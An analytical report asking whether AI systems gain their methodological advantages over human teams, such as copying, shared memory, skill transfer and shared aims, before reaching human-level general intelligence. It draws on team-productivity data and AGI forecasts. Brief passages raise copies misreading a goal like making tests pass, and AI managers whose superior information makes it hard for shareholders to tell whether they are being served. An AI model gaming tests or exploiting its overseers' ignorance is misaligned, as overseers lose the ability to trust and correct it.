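# Do AI systems gain their main methodological advantages before they reach human-level general intelligence?

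## What does the claim say, and what counts as a methodological advantage?

The claim is that AI systems will gain most of their methodological advantages before they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do essentially all the cognitive work people can do, about as well as people do it. A methodological advantage is a better way of working. For example, an AI system could copy itself, share its memories with the copies and work with them towards a single goal. Few of these advantages depend on the system being clever, so one that still falls short of people might already have them. Discussions of AGI, however, often treat human level as the point at which the large gains start, because a machine as able as a person could also work in these ways.

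Fifty people working on a software project spend a good part of their week keeping one another informed. They hold meetings, write status reports, read colleagues' code and bring new hires up to date. If this takes half of everyone's time, the project gets twenty-five people's worth of design and programming. If the company instead gave the work to an AI system that could keep the whole project in view, it might run the system for as many hours in total as the fifty people worked. Suppose the system is a worse programmer than they are, does only three-quarters as much per hour as a person does when designing or programming, and leaves a few pieces that are too hard for it to people. Because it spends no time briefing colleagues, it would still produce about thirty-seven people's worth of work, half as much again as the team.

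The system in this example has less ability but a better method. Ability means how hard a task a system can do, whatever method it uses. A methodological advantage is a gain from how workers divide, communicate, record, check and pass on their work, while their ability stays fixed.

People would call a clever shortcut a better method, but under the definitions above, a shortcut that a single worker finds for a single problem belongs to ability. Suppose two cyclists start 20 miles apart and each ride towards the other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15. How far does the fly travel before they meet? A solver could add up the legs of the flight as an infinite series, but it is quicker to see that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the period when GPT-4 was new, uses this puzzle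 to explain how talent compounds. In its example, a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, and who spends twice as long on each, takes four times as long overall.

Speed and stamina are real advantages, but they also fall outside the definition because they don't come from a system's way of working. A system that thinks faster than a person, or never tires, keeps that advantage even in a badly run team.

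### The argument in four premises

1. Human groups lose much of their output to slow communication, long training and conflicting aims, and the work itself does not require these losses.
2. AI systems can avoid them.
3. AI systems can avoid them while still less able than people.
4. The gains from better methods that remain after human level are smaller than the gains that came before it.

If all four hold, AI systems make most of their methodological gains before they reach human-level general intelligence. The argument has no canonical author, and some parts of it are better supported than others.

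The premises about human losses and about escaping them have the longest history. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, listed four co-operative advantages that a mind running on a computer might have over people. It could copy itself, while a human worker needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work. Its copies could share one set of goals, which would remove the incentive that the economist Mancur Olson found in large groups, where each member does better by leaving the effort to others because their own contribution makes a negligible difference. The copies would misunderstand one another less than people do, because they would start with nearly the same concepts, while people attach somewhat different concepts to the same words. Any copy that mastered a skill could pass it to all the others.

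Sotala also discussed an objection, which he credits to Bach, that companies, churches and governments are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AGI would only give them more of the same. He replied that human organisations become less efficient as they grow, and that small interest groups inside them can capture their goals. This is close to the premise about human losses, though Sotala did not quantify the loss.

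None of this places the gains before human level. The minds in Sotala's survey are either AGIs or uploads (human minds copied into software), so they have general intelligence from the start. Second Thoughts comes nearer to separating method from ability. It suggests that AI workers could share memories directly, and that a team could clone its one expert instead of waiting for them. Second Thoughts estimates that these and some other advantages could let AI workers get several times as much done as people of equal intelligence and experience. This estimate is a guess, and it again compares workers of equal ability. It also combines advantages that the definitions above keep separate, counting focus and freedom from illness alongside better communication.

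So most of the dispute is about the two later premises. The argument for early gains is that copying a program is equally easy whether the program is brilliant or mediocre, and mediocre workers can use a shared file too. The argument against is that using these methods takes some ability. A worker who cannot tell that a colleague's result is wrong gains little from receiving it instantly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) makes a similar point about cars: if computers react quickly but cannot yet drive safely, nobody can combine their reaction speed with a human's steering. In the same way, a methodological advantage can go unused until the weakest skill it depends on is good enough.

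Without the premise about what remains, the argument shows only that *some* gains come early. Sotala's own list gives a reason to doubt that premise. Besides plain copying and better messages, it includes minds that exchange thoughts directly, merge, or build new mental modules to translate between one another's concepts. Sotala thought that nearly all the advantages other than hardware and copying depend on minds being easy to modify. If only very able systems can make such modifications, and the modifications turn out to matter a great deal, then much of the gain from method comes after systems reach human level.

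The claim doesn't specify how much AI systems will gain in total. Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at developing AI. Even a thousandfold difference would be compatible with early gains from method if most of the later growth came from ability.

### One worker or many copies

An AI system could reduce communication overhead in two ways. It could do the whole project as one worker, with the plans, code and history all in view, so that no communication is needed. Or many copies could share the work, as people do, but communicate better than people do. The fifty-person example assumed a single worker, while most of Sotala's co-operative advantages apply to teams of copies.

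Evidence about one route often has no bearing on the other. If experiments found that agents (language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as search or a computer terminal) misread each other's messages and duplicate each other's work, the team route would look unpromising, but a single system with a large enough memory could still do the work. If a model lost track of its own plans after a week, that would count mostly against the single-worker route, since a team can divide a long project into short pieces.

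A single worker has to do the work in sequence, so a lone system can finish as soon as a team of twenty-five people only if it works twenty-five times as fast as a person. If it can't, the project needs several workers, and they again have to communicate. Being copies of one another does not guarantee that they will co-operate well. Sotala noted that uploads might co-operate no better than present-day people, in which case having a large number of them could be a disadvantage.

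Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's in-house institute, suggest that AGI may come through "societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model". Suppose that a hundred weak agents, well organised, could together do everything a person can. If they count as one human-level system, then the gains from organising them must have come before human level, and the claim is true by definition. It is more informative to measure each agent's ability by what it can do alone and to count what organisation adds as method.

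### Measuring the gain

Two quantities make the claim precise. The first, the method multiplier, is the output of AI workers using their best way of working, divided by the output of the same workers when they have to work as people do, with the same amount of computation in both cases. In the fifty-person example, fifty AI workers who each worked at three-quarters of a person's rate and lost half their time to briefing one another would produce about nineteen people's worth of work. The system that held the whole project produced about thirty-seven, so the multiplier is 2. Speed and stamina raise both figures equally and cancel out. The multiplier can't fall below 1, because AI workers with no better method can always work as people do.

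The early share is the part of the final gain that arrives before human level:

early share = ln(multiplier before human level) / ln(final multiplier)

The claim holds if this share is more than one half. For example, if the multiplier reaches 8 before human level and eventually 20, the early share is ln 8 / ln 20, or about 0.69, so the claim holds.

The logarithm counts doublings. Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, and going from 8 to 20 takes about one and a third more. This suits a question about the pace of progress, where a gain in output matters in proportion to what came before. But on a plain count of added output, the rise from 1 to 8 supplies 7 of the 19 units gained, about 37 per cent, so the same history would count against the claim. A reader who cares more about the total work done than about growth rates could reasonably prefer the plain count.

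With logarithms, the test is whether the multiplier before human level exceeds the square root of the final multiplier. An early multiplier of 8 is therefore enough for any final multiplier below 64. If better methods eventually multiplied output by 500, the early share would drop to about a third. The final multiplier is unknown, and measuring present systems cannot determine it.

### Why human level is a range, and where AI stands

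AI systems' skills are too uneven for "before human level" to refer to a single date. To replace a person at a job, a system has to be good enough at every skill the job needs, and by then it will probably be far better than people at several of them. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe in all conditions. The first system to reach human level on every skill would therefore be well beyond it on most. Human level isn't a fixed standard either, because people's skills differ widely and how far a machine is ahead or behind changes from task to task.

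Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes two thresholds, as The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years later. Working methods could improve a good deal in that time. Suppose the multiplier was 4 when minimal AGI arrived, 8 when full AGI arrived, and 20 in the end. The early share would be 0.46 by the first threshold and 0.69 by the second, so the claim would be false if human-level meant minimal AGI and true if it meant full AGI. In this report, human-level general intelligence means the ability to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do, about as well as they do it, which is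 much closer to Legg's full AGI.

As of late 2026, the people building these systems think AI is close to human-level general intelligence but has not reached it. The DeepMind Institute, a think tank that Google DeepMind launched in September, introduces its opening essay, by Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, with the words "As we near AGI". According to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* (2026), the institute's directors also concede that the technology still lacks consistency and creativity. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis had said that the systems were very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others, whereas an AGI should behave consistently across all cognitive tasks. Inconsistency matters more for the single-worker route than a lack of brilliance, because a system that works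 alone on a project for months has no colleague to catch its mistakes.

Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, has shortened his forecast during the year. In April he called AGI very likely within five years and named computing power as the largest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. In May he told Axios that it could take four years or less (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026), and in June, according to the Chinese report, he gave a window of three to five years. By October he was speaking of two to three years, which Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, translates into roughly 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala adds that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the exact path is uncertain. Hassabis had already stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis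 steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026).

By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In his proposed "Einstein Test", a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Legg expects the lower threshold sooner, with a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to The Decoder. Adding the three to six years he expects between minimal and full AGI puts full AGI in the early 2030s, somewhat later than Hassabis's date for what sounds like much the same thing.

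AI company leaders' recent forecasts have been more accurate than their interest in short timelines would suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous eighteen months of progress and found that professional forecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly expected too little. Company leaders had expected slightly too much, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Nobody knows whether longer forecasts slip by the same factor. If they do, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine.

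If most methodological gains come early, measurements of today's systems already include some of them, so a forecast that adds them again at human level counts them twice. If most come late, a forecast that extends today's trends will underestimate the pace of progress at the start of takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

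## How much do human groups lose to communication, training and conflicting aims?

In the invented example of the fifty-person software team, members lost half their time to keeping one another informed. Programmers who answer surveys report spending much less of their week on communication. Time spent communicating is the easiest loss to measure, but groups also lose output when people redo each other's thinking, spend decades in training, or put their careers ahead of the work.

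### Why larger groups lose more

A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. Five people make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225, so a team ten times as large has over a hundred times as many pairs. If each pair needed fifteen minutes a week, each member of a team of five would spend an hour a week talking, and each member of a team of fifty would spend just over twelve hours. At about eighty people, talking would take up half of a forty-hour week, and each further hire would lower the team's total output.

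The formula gives the number of conversations a group could need. The actual number is usually far lower, because real organisations don't let everyone talk to everyone. A strict hierarchy of fifty people has only 49 reporting lines. But information then passes through managers, who shorten it and sometimes garble it, and two people who need each other's results may never find out.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, added programmers to a project that was behind schedule and later concluded that this had delayed it further. Brooks's law, from his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he called this an "outrageous oversimplification". Newcomers have to learn the project before they are useful, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing the work. Suppose ten programmers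 take on five more, who need a month to learn and meanwhile use up half the time of five colleagues. The team falls behind during the first month and only catches up to where it would have been without them halfway through the second. The hiring therefore makes things worse if the deadline is a month away, but helps if it is a year away.

Later researchers have mostly asked instead how output varies with team size over many months. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) sampled 201 open-source projects, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people, from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They estimated that doubling a team reduces each member's output by 22 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure of output, so the team as a whole produces 40 to 56 per cent more. If the same rate holds with each doubling, a team that grows from five people to forty produces 2.7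 to 3.8 times as much with eight times the staff.

These figures compare teams whose members edit the code of equally many colleagues and rewrite other people's code equally often. Without those corrections, the same data imply a drop of only about 13 to 21 per cent per doubling. Output was lower where people spent more of their edits on code that someone else had written, which fits the idea that understanding a colleague's work takes time. But part of the drop may have nothing to do with communication. Popular projects attract people who fix one bug and leave, and Gote and colleagues count anyone who contributed code during a 42-week period as a member. Average output would fall as such people joined, even if communication took no time.

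Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated the analysis on ten of the projects, using four different programs to extract the data. With all four, output per person was lower in larger teams. It was about 30 per cent lower per doubling of team size when measured in commits (saved batches of changes), but nearly half lower when measured in changes in the number of functions. By the second measure, doubling a team adds very little to its total output. Some of the other relationships, including the ones behind the corrections, varied a lot from program to program. The study is therefore better evidence that output per person falls than of how much it falls.

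Researchers have disagreed even about whether larger software teams produce more or less per person. Sornette's team at ETH Zurich found that output grew more than proportionally with team size in 104 of 164 projects, while Scholtes's team, also at ETH Zurich, found that it grew less than proportionally in all 58 of theirs. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette attributed the difference to the choice of projects, since Scholtes had picked only those with more than fifty developers. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), Gut and Goldman applied each team's method to the other's projects and found that the choice of projects explained only part of the gap. Sornette's method apparently discarded every estimate that was not highly significant, which removed those near zero, and Scholtes's results depended strongly on the first few days of each project. Gut and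 Goldman also cite a study of company software by Lavazza and colleagues, who in most cases could not establish any effect of scale.

Large open-source teams probably lose output per person, but small ones may not. Nobody has a reliable figure for companies. When economists model research, they allow for a similar loss, called the parallelisation penalty.

### How much of the week goes on communication

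Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 Microsoft developers how they had spent the past five working days in *Time Warp* (2025). The developers spent about 12 per cent of their time on communication and meetings, 11 per cent writing new code and 5 per cent reviewing colleagues' code. Only 8 per cent of those invited replied, and the week may not have been typical because Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers reported spending 17.5 per cent of their week in meetings and 29 per cent writing code.

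*Knowledge Activation* (2026) gathers surveys in which active coding takes up 11 to 16 per cent of the week. Only some of the remaining time is overhead from working in a group, because a programmer working alone would still have to debug, run tests and work out what the existing code does.

Researchers spend more of their week communicating. In *The Long, Lonely Job of Homo Academicus*, Ziker describes a study in which trained students asked professors at Boise State University to account for every hour of the previous day. *Time Distribution of Faculty Workload at Boise State University* gives the sample as thirty people and 166 days in April 2013. According to In Trust's *What do professors do all day?*, they worked 61 hours a week on average and spent 17 per cent of that time in meetings and 13 per cent on email. Some of those meetings were with students and therefore count as teaching,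 which is part of a professor's output. Ziker also found that the professors spent most of their time working alone.

The highest figures come from office work in general. According to Microsoft's *Will AI Fix Work*, people spent 57 per cent of their time in the company's office programs on meetings, chat and email, and the other 43 per cent on documents, spreadsheets and presentations. These figures leave out work in other programs or away from the screen, and Microsoft was promoting AI tools as the remedy. Whittaker (1994) cites older questionnaires in which people estimated that face-to-face interaction alone took 25 to 70 per cent of their time, depending on the job.

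Suppose a worker spends a share c of each hour communicating and the rest producing output. If communication took no time, the worker could produce for the whole hour, and output would rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − c). If c is 40 per cent, the limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

| Who | Share of time communicating | Most that free communication could multiply output by |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft developers (Kumar and colleagues) | 12% | 1.14 |
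| 21 developers, meetings only (*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*) | 17.5% | 1.21 |
| Boise State professors (In Trust) | 30% | 1.43 |
| Users of office programs (Microsoft) | 57% | 2.33 |
| Older questionnaires, face-to-face only (Whittaker) | 25–70% | 1.33–3.33 |

Removing communication would therefore give programmers and researchers a useful gain, but much less than a tenfold one. AI workers could get most of that gain without perfect communication. If communication takes 40 per cent of working time, making it ten times faster multiplies output by 1.56, which is 87 per cent of the maximum gain on a logarithmic scale.

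People can recover some of this loss themselves by writing instead of talking. Only one person at a time can usefully talk, and at an ordinary 150 words a minute, a speaker gets through 9,000 words in an hour while everyone else listens. Palme points out in *Effect of speed of writing, reading, talking and listening* that each participant in a five-person meeting talks for a fifth of the time on average. In Palme's example, a message that takes 3.6 minutes to type takes less than half a minute to read, so 33 people can hold a discussion by email and still each spend a fifth of their time contributing.

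### Losses that time surveys miss

The ceiling includes only the hours people recognise as communication. A programmer who spends an afternoon working out why a colleague wrote a function a certain way will probably record the time as coding or debugging, even though the colleague already knew the answer. If the two misunderstood each other in a short meeting and the programmer then built the wrong thing, the survey would count only the meeting as communication and the wasted hours as productive work.

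Workers also lose more to interruptions than the minutes the interruptions take. Microsoft's *Breaking down infinite workday* (2025) reports that the average worker receives 117 emails and 153 chat messages a day. Its figure of an interruption every two minutes applies only to the fifth of users who receive the most. An earlier Microsoft survey found that 68 per cent of people felt they lacked enough uninterrupted time to focus. Neither study measured how much output was lost to interruptions.

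The loss to training is easier to estimate. A scientist who starts school at six, begins research at 28 and retires at 65 spends 22 years learning and 37 working. If learning were instantaneous and those 22 years went into research, lifetime output would rise by about 60 per cent. This probably understates the value of copying skills, because training can't supply a second expert to a project that needs one this month, and most students never equal the best person in their field, even after decades of training.

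Rest looks like the biggest loss. In *Advancing science or advancing careers?*, full-time researchers reported working an average of 47 of the 168 hours in a week. A researcher who never stopped would work 3.6 times as many hours. The method multiplier excludes this gain because it comes from stamina.

The loss from conflicting aims may be the hardest to measure, because the people responsible have reasons to hide it. Sotala gives lobbying as an example of free riding. A large company may pay to lobby for a law that benefits its whole industry, while smaller firms leave it to bear the cost, so the industry lobbies less than would serve it best. The evidence from inside organisations is only suggestive. In Microsoft's survey, just 35 per cent of people thought they would be missed in most of their meetings. Some of the others presumably attend because staying away would look bad, though people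 also said they went hoping to hear something useful.

### Yudkowsky's list

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to account for all of these losses together when he asked how much computing power an AI would need to compete with human civilisation at science. A simple count of everyone's neurons, synapses and firing rates gives about 10^26 operations a second, but Yudkowsky argued that only a small part of this is used on scientific problems. Most people are not scientists, and some scientists may contribute nothing important. Scientists spend years at school learning what others already know, and they lose more time to sleep and other work. They communicate by speech and other narrow channels, so each listener has to rebuild the speaker's idea. Bureaucracies throw away good work or steer good people towards minor problems. Even while a scientist is thinking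 about a problem, much of the brain is doing something else.

Several modest losses can add up to a large one. Three independent losses of 30 per cent each leave only 34 per cent of the output, so removing all three would nearly triple it. But the items on Yudkowsky's list overlap, and he gives figures for hardly any of them. Several, such as sleep and the idle parts of the brain, are not methodological. Time spent on other duties is often not wasted either. In *Requisitioned academic time*, Chinese university teachers reported about 27 hours of research a week, but many of their remaining hours went to necessary work with students.

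Yudkowsky himself raises an objection in the style of the economist Robin Hanson, who asks of every supposed human handicap why AIs would not share it. Humanity can't put everyone into research because people also have to grow food and run hospitals, and AIs might also have to spend most of their effort supporting themselves. Yudkowsky replies that a person needs a whole human brain even for repetitive work, whereas an AI could do easy paid jobs with a small amount of computing power and use the rest for science. But other AIs would compete for those jobs and push down the pay, so his reply works best if one AI is well ahead of the others.

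Yudkowsky's main example of how badly people combine their abilities is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team. More than fifty thousand people took part in the team at least once, and about five thousand voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master gave advice. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Yudkowsky concluded that the World Team played far better than its strongest member could have alone, but that five thousand people together had still lost to one. He argued that AIs could have copied the best player's skill to all the others. He added that one AI could have analysed a position and passed that exact state of mind to a hundred more, each of which would have explored a different variation.

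The game is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky acknowledged in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World Team's forum during the game, while the team had no access to his thoughts, and that this weakened the evidence "substantially". Counting brains is also odd when most of the voters were far too weak to help. Five thousand amateurs will mostly endorse what the experts recommend, so the contest was closer to Kasparov against a handful of strong players. The comparison that favours human groups is between the team and its own best member, and it doesn't depend on brain counts.

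### What if research is hard to divide?

Yudkowsky judges that science made no more progress from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970, even though the number of scientists grew enormously during the twentieth century. It seemed to him that an extra decade helped far more than extra people. He admits that this is an impression and that the sociology of science is not his field.

He considers several explanations, which differ on whether AIs would suffer the same loss. Perhaps problems get harder about as fast as fields add scientists. Or science may be inherently serial, with important discoveries depending on earlier ones. Once the best-placed researchers are working on the next step, everyone else has little to contribute until they finish. If either explanation is right, human scientists already work together about as efficiently as the problems permit, and a large population of AIs would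 face the same limit.

Work that must be done in sequence can severely limit how much faster a group is than one person, as shown by Amdahl's law, a formula from computing that Sotala cites. If n workers can share a fraction f of a job, and the rest must happen in sequence, they finish it 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one worker would. Suppose 20 per cent of a research programme is serial. A hundred researchers would finish it 4.8 times as fast as one, and a million only 5 times as fast. Perfect communication and shared goals wouldn't change this. A faster thinker could shorten the serial part, but speed is not a methodological advantage.

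Sotala also mentions the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, and that it is mostly the divisible part that grows. So more workers may let a group do more at once, even where they can't finish each task sooner. A laboratory with ten times the staff can test ten times as many drug candidates, even if each trial takes as long as before. Whether that counts as ten times the progress depends on how much the extra candidates are worth.

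Yudkowsky prefers explanations based on human failings. As the physicist Max Planck suggested, a field may not accept a new theory until its older members retire. This delay is also serial, since doubling the number of young scientists doesn't make the old ones retire sooner, but it comes from human stubbornness. Yudkowsky also wonders whether each organisation has room for only a few "heroes", so that other talented people see no status to be won and stop trying, though he concedes that this mechanism is not especially plausible. He further suggests that universities know how to produce PhDs but not scientists, who mostly learn their craft from a few rare teachers.

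His evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because extra scientists would add little under any of them. The GitHub data have the same weakness. A team that doubles in size and produces only 50 per cent more may be losing time to communication, or it may have run out of work that people can do in parallel.

### Which losses belong to people and which to the work

Brooks later separated software's accidental difficulties, which engineers create and can fix, from its essential ones, which are inherent in the problem. The same distinction helps us understand the losses in human groups.

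Training is the clearest example of a loss that comes from the workers being human. Every chemist has to learn chemistry from the beginning, although nothing about chemistry requires this. Slow speech, the need for sleep and the pursuit of status are also human causes of loss. Other delays come from the work itself, because some steps have to wait for earlier results and some experiments take a month no matter who runs them.

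Some of the time people spend communicating is needed for the work itself, and the rest is needed only because they are human. Two programmers whose parts of a system exchange data have to agree on a format, as any other two workers would. If this takes an hour's meeting with six other people present, the extra time is due to their being human. Anyone who changes a piece of code has to know what it does, but only people have to learn this slowly from a colleague. A survey respondent who reports six hours of meetings is counting both kinds of time, so even the ceilings of 1.1 to 1.4 for developers and professors include some time that no better method could free.

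AI could also remove only some of the losses from conflicting aims. Workers without careers wouldn't pad their reports or guard their territory. But the doctors, accountants and patients who will use a new hospital system want different things from it, and whoever builds it will still have to spend time finding out what they want and deciding which of those aims to give up.

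## Which of these limits can an AI system avoid before it is as able as a person?

Engineers can copy an AI system, run it all night, give it a project's documents to read, and train it on the output of a better system. People supply most of the ability these methods need, so they can work even when the system itself has little. Other advantages depend on the system's own judgement. For example, an AI manager that learns from a thousand copies of itself has to work out which of their lessons are true, because no engineer could do that for it.

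Apart from enough hardware, Sotala's main condition was that minds be easy to understand and modify, though he took seriously the possibility that they would not be. If a mind's overall behaviour did not follow in any traceable way from its parts, nobody could work out which part to change. Present language models are rather like this. They consist of billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody can read like a program. Yet engineers modify these models all the time, because training automatically adjusts the weights in small steps towards better answers. Sotala had foreseen a cruder method of the same kind, in which a mind makes thousands of altered copies of itself, tests them, and deletes the ones that got worse. A mind can therefore be easy to modify without being easy to understand, so several of the advantages he described could come earlier than his condition suggests.

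### Copying a trained model

A trained model is a file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run many copies, each starting with everything the original learned in training. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines Google running a million copies of its best engineers, and copying whole teams whose members are known to work well together.

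A model does not need to be highly capable to benefit from working with copies of itself. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built teams in which the planner, critic, refiner and solver were all the same small model with different instructions. In one test, a model with 4 billion weights answered 48 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly on its own. Four copies passing text to one another answered 65 per cent correctly, though they wrote nearly twice as much.

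Sotala's hardware condition is also fairly easy to meet, because the computers needed to train a model can run many copies of it. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, while running the model takes roughly two for each token it reads or writes. The computers that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in three months could therefore process 45 trillion in the next three, or about 5.8 million a second, enough for nearly a hundred thousand copies that each write 60 tokens a second. The true number would be several times lower, because writing uses the chips less efficiently than training does, but it would still be in the thousands.

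Whether thousands of copies are worth running depends on what they can do. Robin Hanson, whom Sotala cites, expects owners to add copies until the last one earns only what its hardware costs. Owners of weak models will reach that point sooner, because weak models can do fewer jobs well.

### Working faster and without rest

Sotala describes Carl Shulman's idea that an upload that tires could be replaced with a copy saved while it was rested and keen. Language models already work this way, since every new session starts from the same weights. They are also fast. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed a model with half a billion weights writing 80 tokens in 1.3 seconds, about eighteen times as fast as a person speaks. Larger models are usually slower, and many write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so they don't finish work eighteen times as fast as a person.

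Speed and stamina don't count towards the method multiplier, but the single-worker route depends on both. Long unattended work also takes some ability, because a system that misreads its task at the start of a nine-hour overnight run and doesn't notice will spend all nine hours on the wrong thing.

### Giving every copy the same record

The simplest way to tell many copies about a project is to have each of them read the documents. A model reads much faster than it writes, because it can process all the tokens of a text at once but has to write them one at a time. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, a small model read 332 tokens in 32 milliseconds, or roughly 10,000 a second. At that rate it would read a hundred thousand words of project documents in about 13 seconds. Large models read long documents more slowly, but they should still need far less time than the month the new programmers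 needed in the earlier illustration of Brooks's law.

Engineers can avoid even this repeated reading. As a model reads, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and stores them in a KV cache. The keys determine how much each earlier token affects the next word, and the values determine what it contributes. If several copies of the model need the same document, the first can save its cache, and the others can load it and continue as if they had read the document themselves. The software Zou and colleagues used to run their teams includes this feature.

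A shared record also has to contain something useful, and writing a useful one takes more ability than being one of many copies. Fu and colleagues had one small model write notes on each question for another to read before answering. Notes from a model with half a billion weights raised a slightly larger model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 36 to 41 per cent. When the two swapped roles, the notes lowered the reader's accuracy from 38 to 32 per cent. On tasks with the longest documents, notes made almost no difference.

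By 2026 much better models routinely kept notes and shared files, though teams of them still lost track of one another's work. Sharing everything also means that a mistake in the record reaches every copy of the model at once.

### Passing on a skill

People can share a record too, even if they read it more slowly, but they can't pass on a skill without teaching it. Sotala imagined minds exchanging self-contained skill modules. AI companies come close to this by training a model once and copying it, so that every copy has the skills it learned. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel.

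Engineers can also merge skills that separate copies learned. Suppose they take a model with weights w and train one copy on programming, which changes its weights by p, and another on law, which changes them by q. They can then build a third model with weights

w + ap + bq

where a and b, usually between 0 and 1, set how much of each change to keep. The merged model has some of both skills, though the changes can interfere with each other. Merging works best between close relatives. In two models that engineers trained separately, weights in the same position may do unrelated jobs, and their sum may do neither.

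A tidier method stores the new skill in a small add-on called an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of ways models can communicate without text, lists a system whose agents use one base model with adapters. This is about as close as current systems come to Sotala's skill modules.

Distillation works even between unrelated models. A "teacher" model answers a large number of questions, and engineers train a "student" to give the same answers. Zou's and Fu's teams both used small Qwen3 models, which Alibaba made partly by distilling larger ones. The student takes less computing power to run, but it usually loses some of the skill and picks up the teacher's mistakes. Liu also mentions a system that trains a single model to do internally what several agents had done by debating. The better method then becomes part of the model's own ability,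 so a measurement that holds ability fixed won't show the gain.

None of this requires a very capable model, because engineers choose the training material and test the result. It is harder to pass on what a copy learns while it works. After six months on a project, a person knows a great deal that they have never written down. A language model's weights ordinarily don't change while it works, so anything it learns has to go into its notes or into the next round of training.

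Patel thinks models will either learn on the job soon, which would make training them in practice environments pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI is not imminent. If learning on the job and AGI arrive together, copies of a model won't be able to pool their experience fully until about human level, so this advantage won't come early. Notes and regular retraining already let copies share experience more slowly, but it is unclear how much of the benefit they capture. This matters a lot for the claim that AI systems gain their main advantages early, because long experience is one of the main things that make a senior colleague valuable.

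### Sharing one aim

Copies of one model with the same instructions have no careers or departments to protect, however capable the model is. Sotala suggested that copies might even co-operate perfectly without enforcement, and that an upload might accept deletion as long as its other copies carried on. Agent systems already start a copy for a small job and shut it down afterwards.

Even when copies of an AI system have no rival aims, they can still have the wrong aim. An instruction such as "make the tests pass" can be interpreted in several ways, and copies that misread it will tend to misread it in the same way. A copy may therefore be poor at checking another copy's work. Fifty people with different ideas about what a customer wants will waste time arguing, but some of them may be right. Copies can avoid office politics however limited their ability, but they need a fair amount of ability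 to pursue what people meant.

Patel expects automation to move the conflict from inside the firm to between its managers and shareholders. In his automated firm, every employee works only for the firm's profits. But the AI managers know everything about the business and the shareholders know almost nothing, so the shareholders find it harder than before to tell whether the managers are serving them.

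### Which parts of an automated firm need human-level workers?

Patel says he is describing AGIs that "can do basically anything any human can do", and he is only 25 per cent sure that firms of them will work roughly as he describes. He writes that the AGIs' collective advantages "have nothing to do with raw IQ". If that were entirely true, weaker systems would have the same advantages, and he wouldn't need to assume AGI.

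Patel's main example is an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of it replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer's message. A central copy, "mega-Sundar", absorbs what the others learn and sends out specialised versions of itself. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for mega-Sundar, which might use that power to simulate how regulators would react if the company bought eBay.

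This part of the firm does need very able workers. Copying a manager 30,000 times is no harder than copying a clerk, but copies of a mediocre manager would make the same bad decision in 30,000 places. A human company would have some good managers who noticed the mistake. The central copy needs even better judgement, because it has to reconcile millions of reports, many of them contradictory or wrong. Giving it more computing power helps only if it makes better decisions when it thinks for longer.

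Patel's distilled specialists could come much earlier. He expects them to differ mainly in skills and to share most of their factual knowledge, because facts take so little space to store. He points out that a model with 7 billion weights already contained more knowledge about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has.

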